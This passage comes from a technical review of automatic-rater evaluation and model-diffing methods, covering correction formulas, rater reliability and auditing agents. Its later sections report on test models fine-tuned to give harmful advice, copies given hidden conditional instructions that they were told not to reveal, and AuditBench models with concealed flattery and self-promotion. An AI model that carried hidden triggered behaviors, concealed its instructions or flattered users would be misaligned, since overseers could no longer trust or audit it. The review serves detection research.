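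Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each model, and making a weaker claim if it is low or differs much between models. Even when the measure passes this check, the correction can make the estimate worse. On math questions, where the rater's quality didn't clearly differ between the models, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. The uncorrected estimate was −4.6 and the shared correction gave −8.9, and both intervals were below zero.

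If an evaluator knows the error rates only roughly, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single corrected figure. For example, if each of the two error rates could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, an observed share of 60% could come from a true share of 50% to 83%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a rater's error rates into the estimate, and an extension lets them vary between groups of outputs.

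### Adding more raters

Averaging several raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine raters from seven model families, mainly on classifying how two sentences are related. Their errors were correlated enough that the panel was worth about two independent raters. An average correlation of about 0.44 between nine raters' errors is enough to have this effect. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any of the data sets.

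Asking the same rater repeatedly has a similar problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. A panel can still help measure how much a result depends on the rater.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach is to have people label a random sample of the pairs and measure directly how far the rater's average is from theirs. This is called prediction-powered inference. With *n* human-labeled pairs and *N* pairs that only the rater has judged, the estimate is

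$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{y}_i}_{\text{rater's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)}_{\text{average correction}},$$

where *y* is the human label, $\tilde{y}$ is the rater's, and 1 means that A shows more of the trait.

The rater that reports 60% when the true share is 50% judges 5,000 pairs. People label another 200 pairs, which the rater also judges. If people pick A in 100 of those 200 and the rater picks A in 120, the correction is −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the rater favors A or estimate its error rates in each direction.

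The standard method, often called PPI, gives the rater's labels full weight, which can make the estimate worse than human labels alone if the rater is poor. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies them by a weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde{y}}_{\text{rater only}} - \bar{\tilde{y}}_{\text{labeled}}\right).$$

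The three terms are the average human label, the rater's average on the pairs that only it judged, and its average on the pairs that people labeled. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the best value of λ is about 0.6. The table compares the expected results of five methods on these pairs.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone, 5,000 pairs | 60% | ±1.4 points |
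| Human labels alone, 200 pairs | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction with estimated accuracy rates | 50% | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The rater alone has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true share. The order of the other methods isn't specific to this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction with estimated accuracy rates. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is as precise as any estimate from such data can be without further assumptions.

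Still, the gain over human labels alone is modest. In the example, 5,000 ratings make 200 human labels as informative as about 310. Boyeau and colleagues tested the tuned method on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes for 20 models, with GPT-4o mini as the rater. They estimated the models' Bradley–Terry scores from a few of the human votes and all of the rater's votes. Adding the rater's votes increased the effective number of human votes by 20% to 25%, and by up to 35% with other raters.

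Dorner and colleagues show that there is a limit to the savings. Even with unlimited ratings, the effective number of human labels grows by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the rater's labels and the true ones. They prove that if the rater agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, this factor can't exceed 2. In their experiments on a knowledge test and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong raters judged a much weaker model.

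This limit matters most for judgments of correctness, where a new model may know more than the rater. Many other traits are easier to judge. If each model shows more of a trait in half of the pairs and the rater is right 95% of the time for both models, ρ is 0.9 and the factor is about 5. Fifty human labels combined with the ratings could then give an estimate as precise as more than 250 human labels alone. An evaluator can estimate ρ from a small pilot sample before deciding whether to use the ratings.

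Prediction-powered inference is also less reliable when the rater is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned version correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true value.

The human-labeled pairs have to be representative of the rest. Suppose the evaluator took them from an older comparison in which A was more formal in 80% of pairs. The rater from the example would have reported 78% there, so the correction would be +2 points and the new estimate would be 62% instead of 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the correction that uses the rater's accuracy rates, which would still give 50% if those rates stayed the same. Fiedler's results show that the rates can differ greatly between models. The safest choice is to have people label a random sample of the pairs the claim is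 about.

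## Agreement with human raters and direct measurements

The corrections for rater error treat people's labels as correct. But people disagree with one another, and a direct measurement, such as a word count, may not capture what readers mean by a trait. An evaluator who wants to check an automatic rater against human labels or direct measurements needs to know how well they capture the trait.

### Reliability and validity

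Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, for instance when the same rater judges a pair of responses twice or two people judge it separately. It doesn't guarantee validity, because a rater that always called the longer response more formal would give the same answer every time, whichever response it saw first, but would judge formality poorly.

Low reliability, on the other hand, limits how valid a measurement can appear. If two sets of ratings both contain random noise, their correlation is

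$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. Suppose the human ratings have a reliability of 0.36 and the rater's have no noise. Even a rater that captured exactly what people mean would then correlate with them at only 0.6. A low correlation can therefore be the fault of the human ratings.

### Human and automatic ratings of 25 models

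*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. The prompts invited certain behavior without requiring it. For example, one asked for restaurant recommendations, which leaves room for strong opinions.

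Three automatic raters (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the responses on five traits, and none rated models from its own developer. On the same traits, 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of the responses, about three per response and a median of 37 per model.

Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and calculated the correlation between the human and automatic averages across the 25 models. The mean correlation over the five traits was 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.66. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on the formula above, of what each correlation would be without noise in the human ratings. This estimate treats the automatic ratings as free of noise.

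| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation of human and automatic ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, engages | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
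| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The automatic raters seem to do fairly well on every trait except deference, the only one whose 95% interval includes zero. The corrected figures are rough because the reliabilities are estimated from a small sample. The 25 models are also not independent, since several developers contributed more than one.

### Whether the rater is the better counter

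Contreras also compared the ratings with direct counts. Automatic ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the average number of words in a model's responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The automatic raters may simply be better at detecting length. Contreras instead calls the result verbosity bias, although rating a long response as verbose isn't the same as preferring it.

Noise in the human ratings could explain much of the gap. With a reliability of 0.31, human verbosity ratings couldn't correlate above about 0.56 with anything. Correcting for this unreliability raises their correlation with word count from 0.44 to about 0.79, not far below 0.87.

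Disclaimers provide some evidence that human and automatic raters also use different criteria for verbosity. Human ratings correlated almost as strongly with the number of disclaimers as with the number of words (0.41 and 0.44), while automatic ratings correlated much more strongly with words than with disclaimers (0.87 and 0.48). Noise in the human ratings would lower both human correlations by the same factor, so it can't explain the different pattern. People may have responded more to unrequested material, which is how Contreras defines verbosity, and the automatic raters more to length. But the interval for the human correlation with disclaimers runs from 0.01 to 0.63, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

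A word count is exact, so neither people nor raters are needed to show that A's responses are longer than B's. But a word count can't show that A uses more words than the question needs, so a correlation of 0.87 with word count doesn't show that a rater judges this well. A 400-word answer to a tax question may contain nothing superfluous, and a 150-word answer may be half preamble. People's judgments are the better standard for this claim, but under the usual formula for combining ratings, the evaluator would need about nine times as many, or more than 300 per model, to raise their reliability from 0.31 to 0.8.

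### Traits that a program can count

A program can count words, headings, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links and personal pronouns. It can also check whether a response ends with a question mark, or count how often a model mentions goblins. Unlike the net share, these counts show how much two models differ. The evaluator still has to decide what to count, and whether to count it per response or per word. A model that writes twice as much will probably use more exclamation marks per response, even if it uses fewer per 100 words.

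Other traits have typical phrases that a program can search for. Contreras listed such phrases for disclaimers, offers of further help and refusals, and checked each list against human ratings before relying on it. The refusal list failed this check, with a correlation of −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness, so the models that people found more guarded tended to use fewer of the listed phrases. Contreras doesn't explain why, but a phrase list can miscount refusals. For example, a search for "I can't" would count "I can't recommend this book enough" and miss a response that politely changes the subject.

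There is no obvious way to measure warmth, politeness, humor or confidence by counting features of the text, and the same is true of conciseness in the sense of wasting no words. The amount of formatting is a poor measure of such qualities. In Contreras's data, the amount of markdown had a correlation of 0.11 with human ratings of responsiveness and 0.00 with automatic ones. To measure factual correctness, someone has to check the facts or compare the response with a known answer.

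Counts can also help test a rater on traits that can't be counted, such as warmth. A rater that often misjudges which response has more emojis is unlikely to judge warmth well, though one that is always right about emojis could still judge warmth poorly.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

Models' reports of their own behavior can be reliable without being valid. Contreras gave each model 300 questionnaire items about its own behavior, 30 times each. One item was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The five traits come from statistical analysis of these answers. The answers were very consistent, but their mean correlation with people's ratings of how the same models behaved was only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it far above average.

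On responsiveness, however, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the automatic ratings and only 0.18 with the human ones (p = 0.042 for the difference). An evaluator who checked the self-descriptions only against automatic ratings would have thought them reasonably accurate. The correlation with the automatic ratings remained when Contreras held length, markdown and exclamation marks constant.

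Contreras rightly calls this pattern "suggestive, not established". The evidence is one test on 25 models, with no correction for repeated testing. Correcting for all five traits would require a p-value below 0.01. All three measures could also reflect a single shared quality. If so, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least about 0.31, the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59). The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, but the 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, so the data don't rule out this explanation.

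A model's description of itself is a poor standard for judging a rater. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi had language models talk to another model in roles such as friend or coworker and then rate its personality. Those ratings matched human judgments more closely than the model's self-reports did.

### Choosing a trait when told to

A measurement can also fail to match the claim if it records behavior in an unusual situation. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) describe the personalities of nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 144 traits. They gave each model two traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and told it to adopt one for the conversation without revealing which. An automatic rater, GLM-4.5 Air, then read the response and judged which trait the model had picked.

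Each model had to choose between traits 10,256 times. Krishna and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores but here compare traits rather than models. A high score for "structured" means that the model usually chose that trait over others.

The nine models' trait rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. Traits such as "systematic" and "methodical" ranked near the top, and every model had "sycophantic" among its bottom 15. Traits in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful", varied most. Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers have converged on a similar personality and that the models suppress traits such as sycophancy.

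The scores don't directly support that conclusion, because they reflect choices under instruction rather than default behavior. Few models would choose "sycophantic" if "analytical" were the alternative, but a model that never chooses to flatter may still flatter users when nobody has mentioned flattery. The rater may also misidentify a model's choice, for example by recording "structured" when the model picked "poetic" but kept its usual headings and lists.

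The two kinds of result can diverge widely, as they do for GPT-5.1. In the Elo ranking by Krishna and colleagues, "structured" was 9th for GPT-4o and 1st for GPT-5.1. Findeis and colleagues compared ordinary responses from GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-4o, with no instruction about traits. GPT-5.1-Chat's net share for structured formatting was −0.63, so its responses usually had less structured formatting than GPT-4o's. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since a response can be well organized without headings and the chat version may behave differently from the one Krishna and colleagues tested. But it would be risky to conclude from the Elo ranking that GPT-5.1 is more structured than GPT-4o.

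There are good reasons to use the method to study what models choose. It doesn't rely on questionnaires designed for people or on models' descriptions of themselves. It needs no reference model, because it compares each model's traits only with one another. It can also rank traits such as "mystical", which appear so rarely in ordinary responses that their net share would be close to zero for any two models.

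The rankings also fit users' complaints that GPT-5 seemed colder than GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "enthusiastic" dropped 47 places. Comparing the models' choices with their answers to the same prompts without any instruction would show how well the choices predict default behavior.

### A trait-by-trait check on 101 pairs

Findeis and colleagues tested their automatic raters against people. Two of the researchers labeled 101 response pairs from Chatbot Arena on ten traits without seeing the raters' answers. For each trait, they decided whether the two responses differed and, if so, which showed more of it, the same kind of judgment the raters make. The first version of the paper used only one researcher's labels, so it couldn't show how often two people agree.

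The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rater in the main experiments, with the two people's combined labels. The combined label records a difference if at least one person saw one, unless the two people chose opposite responses. The direction columns cover only pairs where both Gemini's label and the combined label record a difference.

| Trait | Rater and people: is there a difference? | Rater and people: which response? | Two people: is there a difference? | Two people: which response? |
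|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 82% | 95% | 68% | 89% |
| More concise | 59% | 95% | 68% | 89% |
| More structured formatting | 81% | 89% | 73% | 92% |
| More confident statements | 67% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| More factually correct | 82% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | 77% | 67% | 85% | 50% |
| More polite | 74% | 87% | 78% | 100% |
| More avoidant tone | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
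| Refuses to answer | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 91% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Mean | 80% | 88% | 82% | 88% |

On average, the automatic rater agreed with the two people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the automatic rater because the combined labels leave out cases where the two people chose opposite responses. Some of the direction figures are also based on three or fewer pairs. For example, the 67% for following the requested format is consistent with two matches out of three.

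The automatic rater clearly failed on factual correctness. The human raters nearly always agreed on which response was more correct, but the automatic rater matched them only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If its errors are equally common in both directions, a true net share of 0.50 would appear as about 0.14. Other automatic raters, using three votes that had to be unanimous, did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 78% and GPT-5-mini 96%. Both are now old models, and newer ones may well do better.

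When judging conciseness, the rater was right about the direction of the difference 95% of the time, but it agreed with the human raters on whether there was a difference in only 59% of pairs. Here too, the direction of a net share is more trustworthy than its size.

High agreement on whether a difference exists can also be misleading. For politeness, the two people agreed in 78% of pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, so their agreement was barely better than chance. For refusals, kappa was 0.74.

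In a second experiment, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's trait judgments on ten models, each compared with GPT-4o. The two raters gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost the same score for verbosity, 0.74 and 0.75. But for politeness, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 0.47 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it −0.22. Their scores also differed on whether GPT-5.1-Chat uses more casual language than GPT-4o, at 0.03 and 0.63.

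Part of this may be because raters favor models from their own family. Changing the rater typically shifted the difference between two families on a single trait by about 0.1, and the largest shift was 0.54. Findeis and colleagues therefore advise confirming such differences with a rater from another family. If the two raters disagree, only people can determine which is right. For politeness, the evaluator would first have to give them a clearer definition of the trait.

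### When raters agree with one another

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is unsafe to skip the human check even when several automatic raters agree. Three people and five automatic raters, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. One of the three criteria, task quality, was whether an answer met requirements that a reader could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two as subjective. The table gives the average correlations.

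| Criterion | Two people | Two raters | A rater and a person | Rater–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the subjective criteria, the automatic raters agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The second column of correlations alone does not show this problem. The gap was wider for overall verdicts on pairs of answers to medical questions, where Cohen's kappa was 0.445 between automatic raters and 0.128 between automatic raters and people.

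Automatic raters and people have to be compared against the same standard. An average of several people's scores contains less noise than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. On task quality, comparing each automatic rater with the average of three people raises its correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but the two figures use different standards. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by setting one person aside and comparing both that person and the automatic raters with the average of the other two.

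The correlation between two sets of scores is the cosine of the angle between them, so the results can be given as angles. On linguistic acceptability, the angle from the two-person average was 75.4° for the average automatic rater and 64.4° for the remaining person. On task quality, the angles were 60.7° and 56.4°. Further training widened the range of scores that the automatic raters used but barely changed the angle.

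The correlations in the table also show how much a panel of raters could help. If two raters have a correlation of $r_{LL}$ and a rater and a person have one of $r_{LH}$, the average of *K* raters has a correlation with one person of

$$\frac{r_{LH}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (K-1)\,r_{LL}}{K}}},$$

which approaches $r_{LH}/\sqrt{r_{LL}}$ as *K* grows. For linguistic acceptability, five raters would reach 0.30, and an unlimited number of similar raters would reach 0.35. That is no better than asking one other person, at 0.36. For task quality the limit is 0.57, well above the 0.47 between two people, so a panel of raters can be worth the cost when the criterion is easy to verify.

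## Tests on models whose differences are known

To check whether a method built on an automatic rater detects real differences between two models, and reports none when the models are the same, evaluators need pairs of models whose differences they already know. Agreement with people isn't enough, because it shows only that the rater judges pairs of responses much as readers do.

The simplest test compares a model with itself, so any difference the method reports must be false. An evaluator can also give one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as to answer short prompts in French, and check whether the method identifies it. The most realistic option is to fine-tune one copy, which means training it further on examples of a chosen behavior. But fine-tuning usually changes more than the evaluator intended, so the evaluator knows only some of the differences between the copies.

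### Frequency and accuracy

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two methods of finding differences between models. In one, which is similar to VibeCheck, a language model lists the differences. The other uses a sparse autoencoder. Both methods took two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and proposed differences of the form "Model A does X more". To test each proposal, a rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the models' responses to 500 held-out prompts. It chose the response that did X more, or neither, without being told which model was supposed to do X more.

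Suppose that in *n* pairs the rater sides with the proposal *a* times and against it *b* times, and sees no difference in the rest. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the rater sees a difference, and accuracy is the share of those in which the difference goes the predicted way:

$$f = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{acc} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Frequency corresponds to relevance in Feedback Forensics, and 2 × accuracy − 1 corresponds to kappa, so their product is again the net share:

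$$f \times (2\,\text{acc} - 1) = \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

A rare trait that always favors the same model can have the same net share as a common trait that favors it only slightly more often than the other model. Kempf and colleagues give the example of one trait with a frequency of 10% and an accuracy of 100%, and another with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 55%, which both have a net share of 0.10. In 500 pairs, the rare trait favors one model 50 times and the other never, while the common trait splits 275 to 225.

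### Harmful advice and short responses

One of the test models was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. This kind of training tends to make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both methods found the harmful advice when they compared the model with the original, but they described it differently. The table shows some of their proposals, with net shares calculated from the other two figures.

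| Proposed difference in the fine-tuned model | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Presents harmful or counterintuitive advice as a simple, confident solution | Autoencoder | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |
| States false or made-up information | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives much shorter responses | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |

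The most direct description of what the model learned has by far the smallest net share, and VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05 would have excluded it. The rater found a difference in only about 17 of the 500 pairs, probably because few ordinary prompts ask for advice that could do much harm. But the fine-tuned model was worse in all of them, and a developer would want to know that.

The second and third rows have almost the same net share, but for different reasons. Overconfident harmful advice was fairly rare but nearly always came from the fine-tuned model. The rater marked a difference in made-up information more than twice as often, but in over a quarter of those pairs it attributed the made-up information to the original model.

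The largest difference, in response length, was unintended. The fine-tuned model's responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, but only the method based on a language model reported that they were shorter. The autoencoder may have no feature that just means "short". Simply counting words would have revealed the difference.

Across all the tests, the language model's proposals were more abstract than the autoencoder's, and the rater usually accepted more of them when it checked each proposal against the data it was based on.

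### Tables in two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of a commercial model, the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Nobody had published a list of the differences, but a program could check some of the proposed differences afterward. Both methods reported that the preview used more tables. The language model's description was about presenting information in tables, while the autoencoder method's was about the vertical bars and hyphens that form a table in markdown. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of responses with equations in LaTeX, a format for mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

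The rater saw a difference in tables in 11.4% of the held-out pairs, which Kempf and colleagues take as a sign that frequency reflects real behavior. Comparing the net share with the change in the direct count is a closer test, since the two should match if the rater judges only whether a table is present. With an accuracy of 96.5%, the net share is 10.6 percentage points, while the direct count rose by 13.2 percentage points. Sampling error could explain the gap, so the rater did well here.

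But tables are easy to recognize, and the other proposals did less well. On the two fine-tuned models, each method's proposals averaged above 87% accuracy. On the two versions of Gemini, the language model method's proposals averaged 63.4% and the autoencoder method's averaged 72.3%. A method's results on fine-tuned models may therefore overstate how well it would describe an ordinary update.

The direct count also can't show differences that both methods missed. These measures apply only to the differences a method proposes, so a method that found one obvious trait and overlooked ten others could still have perfect accuracy.

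### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts reveals only the differences that those prompts bring out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes agents that write their own prompts. Each agent is a language model that can send prompts to models A and B for up to ten turns. It starts from one of 50 everyday requests, such as how long to boil an egg, and then explores other subjects.

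For each prompt, the agent can ask for up to five responses from each model, so it can see how much a model's responses vary. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. If it sees a pattern, it tries new prompts that might break the pattern. It then reports either one difference and when it occurs, or no difference.

On pairs of real models, 50 runs typically produced nearly 50 findings, and those the researchers spot-checked proved correct. For example, when asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the name and the sex. Another agent found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an invisible line break. No standard list of traits would include either behavior, and on ordinary prompts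 the net share for "names the hero Elias Thorne" would be close to zero.

### Comparing a model with itself

The agents found a difference in almost every run. Google DeepMind tested whether they also did this with identical models, and describes the rate of false findings as generally low. It expects the rate would fall substantially if separate agents proposed and tested the differences.

A simple calculation shows why false findings are a risk. Suppose a model opens half of its responses with a compliment. If an agent collects five responses from each of two identical copies, the chance that one copy compliments the user every time and the other never does is

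$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.2\%.$$

But an agent that checks 100 independent features of this kind has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one perfect split. The agent could rule out nearly all of these coincidences by requesting enough new responses. Its instructions include a 5% significance level but no way to correct for the number of patterns it has considered.

A method that never reported anything would also pass this test, so a low rate of false findings is useful only with evidence that the method can detect real differences. The test also doesn't reveal most rater biases. For example, a rater that favors models from its own family can't favor either side when both responses come from the same model.

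Pope and colleagues tried their system on two models that were nearly the same, Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the held-out test. On prompts that asked the models to finish a sentence from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. Two models can therefore differ even when the system reports no difference on one set of prompts.

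### Recovering a hidden instruction

In another experiment, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy that had a hidden instruction to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. They tested 36 personas, four times each. To avoid making the task too easy, they judged whether the system had identified a persona using only prompts written for the other 35. The system proposed one difference for each of those 35 topics.

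Almost all the proposals passed the held-out test, but on average only 65% named the hidden persona. The others usually described a related trait more vaguely. A description that separates two models well enough to pass a statistical test may therefore not identify what the evaluator changed.

Pope and colleagues count a recovery as successful if at least one of the run's descriptions names the persona, and every run met this lenient standard. If the rater that compared descriptions with personas wrongly accepted 5% of them, independently each time, about 83% of runs would succeed by luck. Errors at that rate can't explain the average match rate of 65%, but they might account for some of the matches for opposition to LGBTQ rights, the persona with the lowest rate, at 10%. The model rarely expressed that view even when instructed to, so any method would have had little to detect.

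Google DeepMind gave its agents a harder problem, because each hidden instruction applied only under a certain condition. The model might have to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words, or avoid the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks. An instruction can change a model's responses even to prompts that don't meet its condition, so the researchers added each instruction only when an automatic rater confirmed that the prompt did. The researchers also instructed the model not to reveal its instructions.

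An agent earned half a point for identifying the condition and half for identifying the behavior, with a quarter point for a version that was too narrow. One agent reported that model A answered in French when an English prompt was shorter than about 175 characters. The true condition was based on word count, but the agent got full marks, which seems fair because the two conditions mostly apply to the same prompts.

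The agents often solved the problem fully or in part, and they were much better at identifying the behavior than the condition. Some conditions were harder to come across. All 50 starting requests were in English, four mentioned an animal and none had spelling errors. In a test where the hidden instructions called for British English when a request had a spelling error, one agent instead reported that the two models gave different answers to "Are you Gemini?" This earned no points, although the difference may have been a real side effect of the instructions.

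### Comparing two models or examining one

Google DeepMind tested whether agents find a hidden behavior more easily when they can examine both the original and altered models than when they can examine only the altered one. Agents often found odd behaviors, such as avoiding the letter "e", just as well from the altered model alone, so the researchers designed three subtler ones. The altered model reversed its usual choice about LaTeX, reversed its usual indentation in Python code, or wrote about 10% more than normal. The researchers produced these changes by having the model rewrite its own responses with as few other edits as possible. Agents that could see both models scored higher for almost every combination of condition and behavior.

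The 10% change shows why a second model helps. A 220-word answer looks normal unless you know that the same model would have written 200 words without the change. Even with both models, a few responses aren't enough to detect the difference. Suppose the length of a model's responses to a given prompt has a standard deviation of 20%. With five responses from each model, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 13%, which is larger than the effect. With five responses from each model to each of ten prompts, the standard error falls to 4%, and a 10% difference becomes detectable.

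The scoring also favors agents that see both models, because only a comparison shows which of a model's habits distinguish it from the other. In one test, the altered model changed its Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both models noticed the new indentation but not what triggered it, and scored 0.5. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby. That could well be true, but the unaltered model presumably does the same, so the finding scored zero.

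### The missed assumption about gender

Kempf et al. and Google DeepMind both tested a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither the two automatic methods nor the agents detected this assumption. All reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed responses, and the agents also reported that it used little formatting and left out disclaimers about being an AI.

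The fine-tuning had worked, since the model did assume a female user on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" Kempf and colleagues therefore checked whether this assumption appeared in the responses their methods had analyzed. A language model judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit it. The researchers collected 200 new responses to each of those prompts from both models. Raters found that fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The two methods' failure to find the difference is therefore little evidence against them, because it was barely present in their data.

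The agents had a better chance of finding the difference, because they could have asked what to wear to a wedding. One of the 50 starting requests asked the model to make fun of the user's outfit. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model rather than the agent, arguing that fine-tuning had produced other differences that were easier to notice. Those differences probably arose because the training examples were short and plain, as a commenter on the post suggested. The commenter proposed giving the original model a hidden instruction that the user is female and fine-tuning it on the resulting responses, which would keep its usual style.

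That would make a better test, but the agents' misses still matter, because real models also differ in many ways at once and a developer may care most about a difference that is hard to notice. Each agent stops after reporting one difference, so 50 agents can easily report the same few obvious ones. Pope and colleagues describe an optional step that could help, in which the system periodically summarizes the differences found so far and prompts the agents to look for others.

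Sometimes a test model doesn't show the intended behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviors. Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked 13 of these models before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They required each model to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The models trained to flatter users and to promote themselves were among those that failed, so a method that finds no extra flattery in the flattery model might be right.

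Fine-tuned models can also be too easy a test for methods that examine a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and these changes reveal what the training was about. An agent with this information was more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details of the training as agents that could only send prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the technique works less well when the training data also include unrelated material, as they usually would in practice.

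### Automatic raters as examiners

Even when the right answer is known, these tests use automatic raters to decide whether a description matches it. Pope and colleagues checked the rater they used for this with their personas. Two of the researchers labeled 60 descriptions and agreed with each other on 77%. The rater agreed with one of them on 83% and with the other on 77%, so it did about as well as a second person.

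Raters were less consistent about the gender assumption. Two responses about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only one as assuming a female user. On English prompts, its ratings also differed from Gemini 3 Flash's on which of the compared models made the assumption more often.

The wording of a difference can affect its rating as much as the behavior it describes. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each proposed difference would be if true, on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain statement that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice scored 2.67. The autoencoder method's statement that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions scored 4.33. Both statements concern the same behavior, and the plain one is surely the more useful warning.

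Evaluators can avoid some of this by testing whether a description helps a rater guess which model wrote a new response, because they can check the guess against their own records. In the persona experiment, Pope and colleagues had a rater score individual responses this way. The rater ranked a response from the altered copy and one from the original in the correct order about 96% of the time when the description named the persona, and still did so 90% of the time when it didn't.
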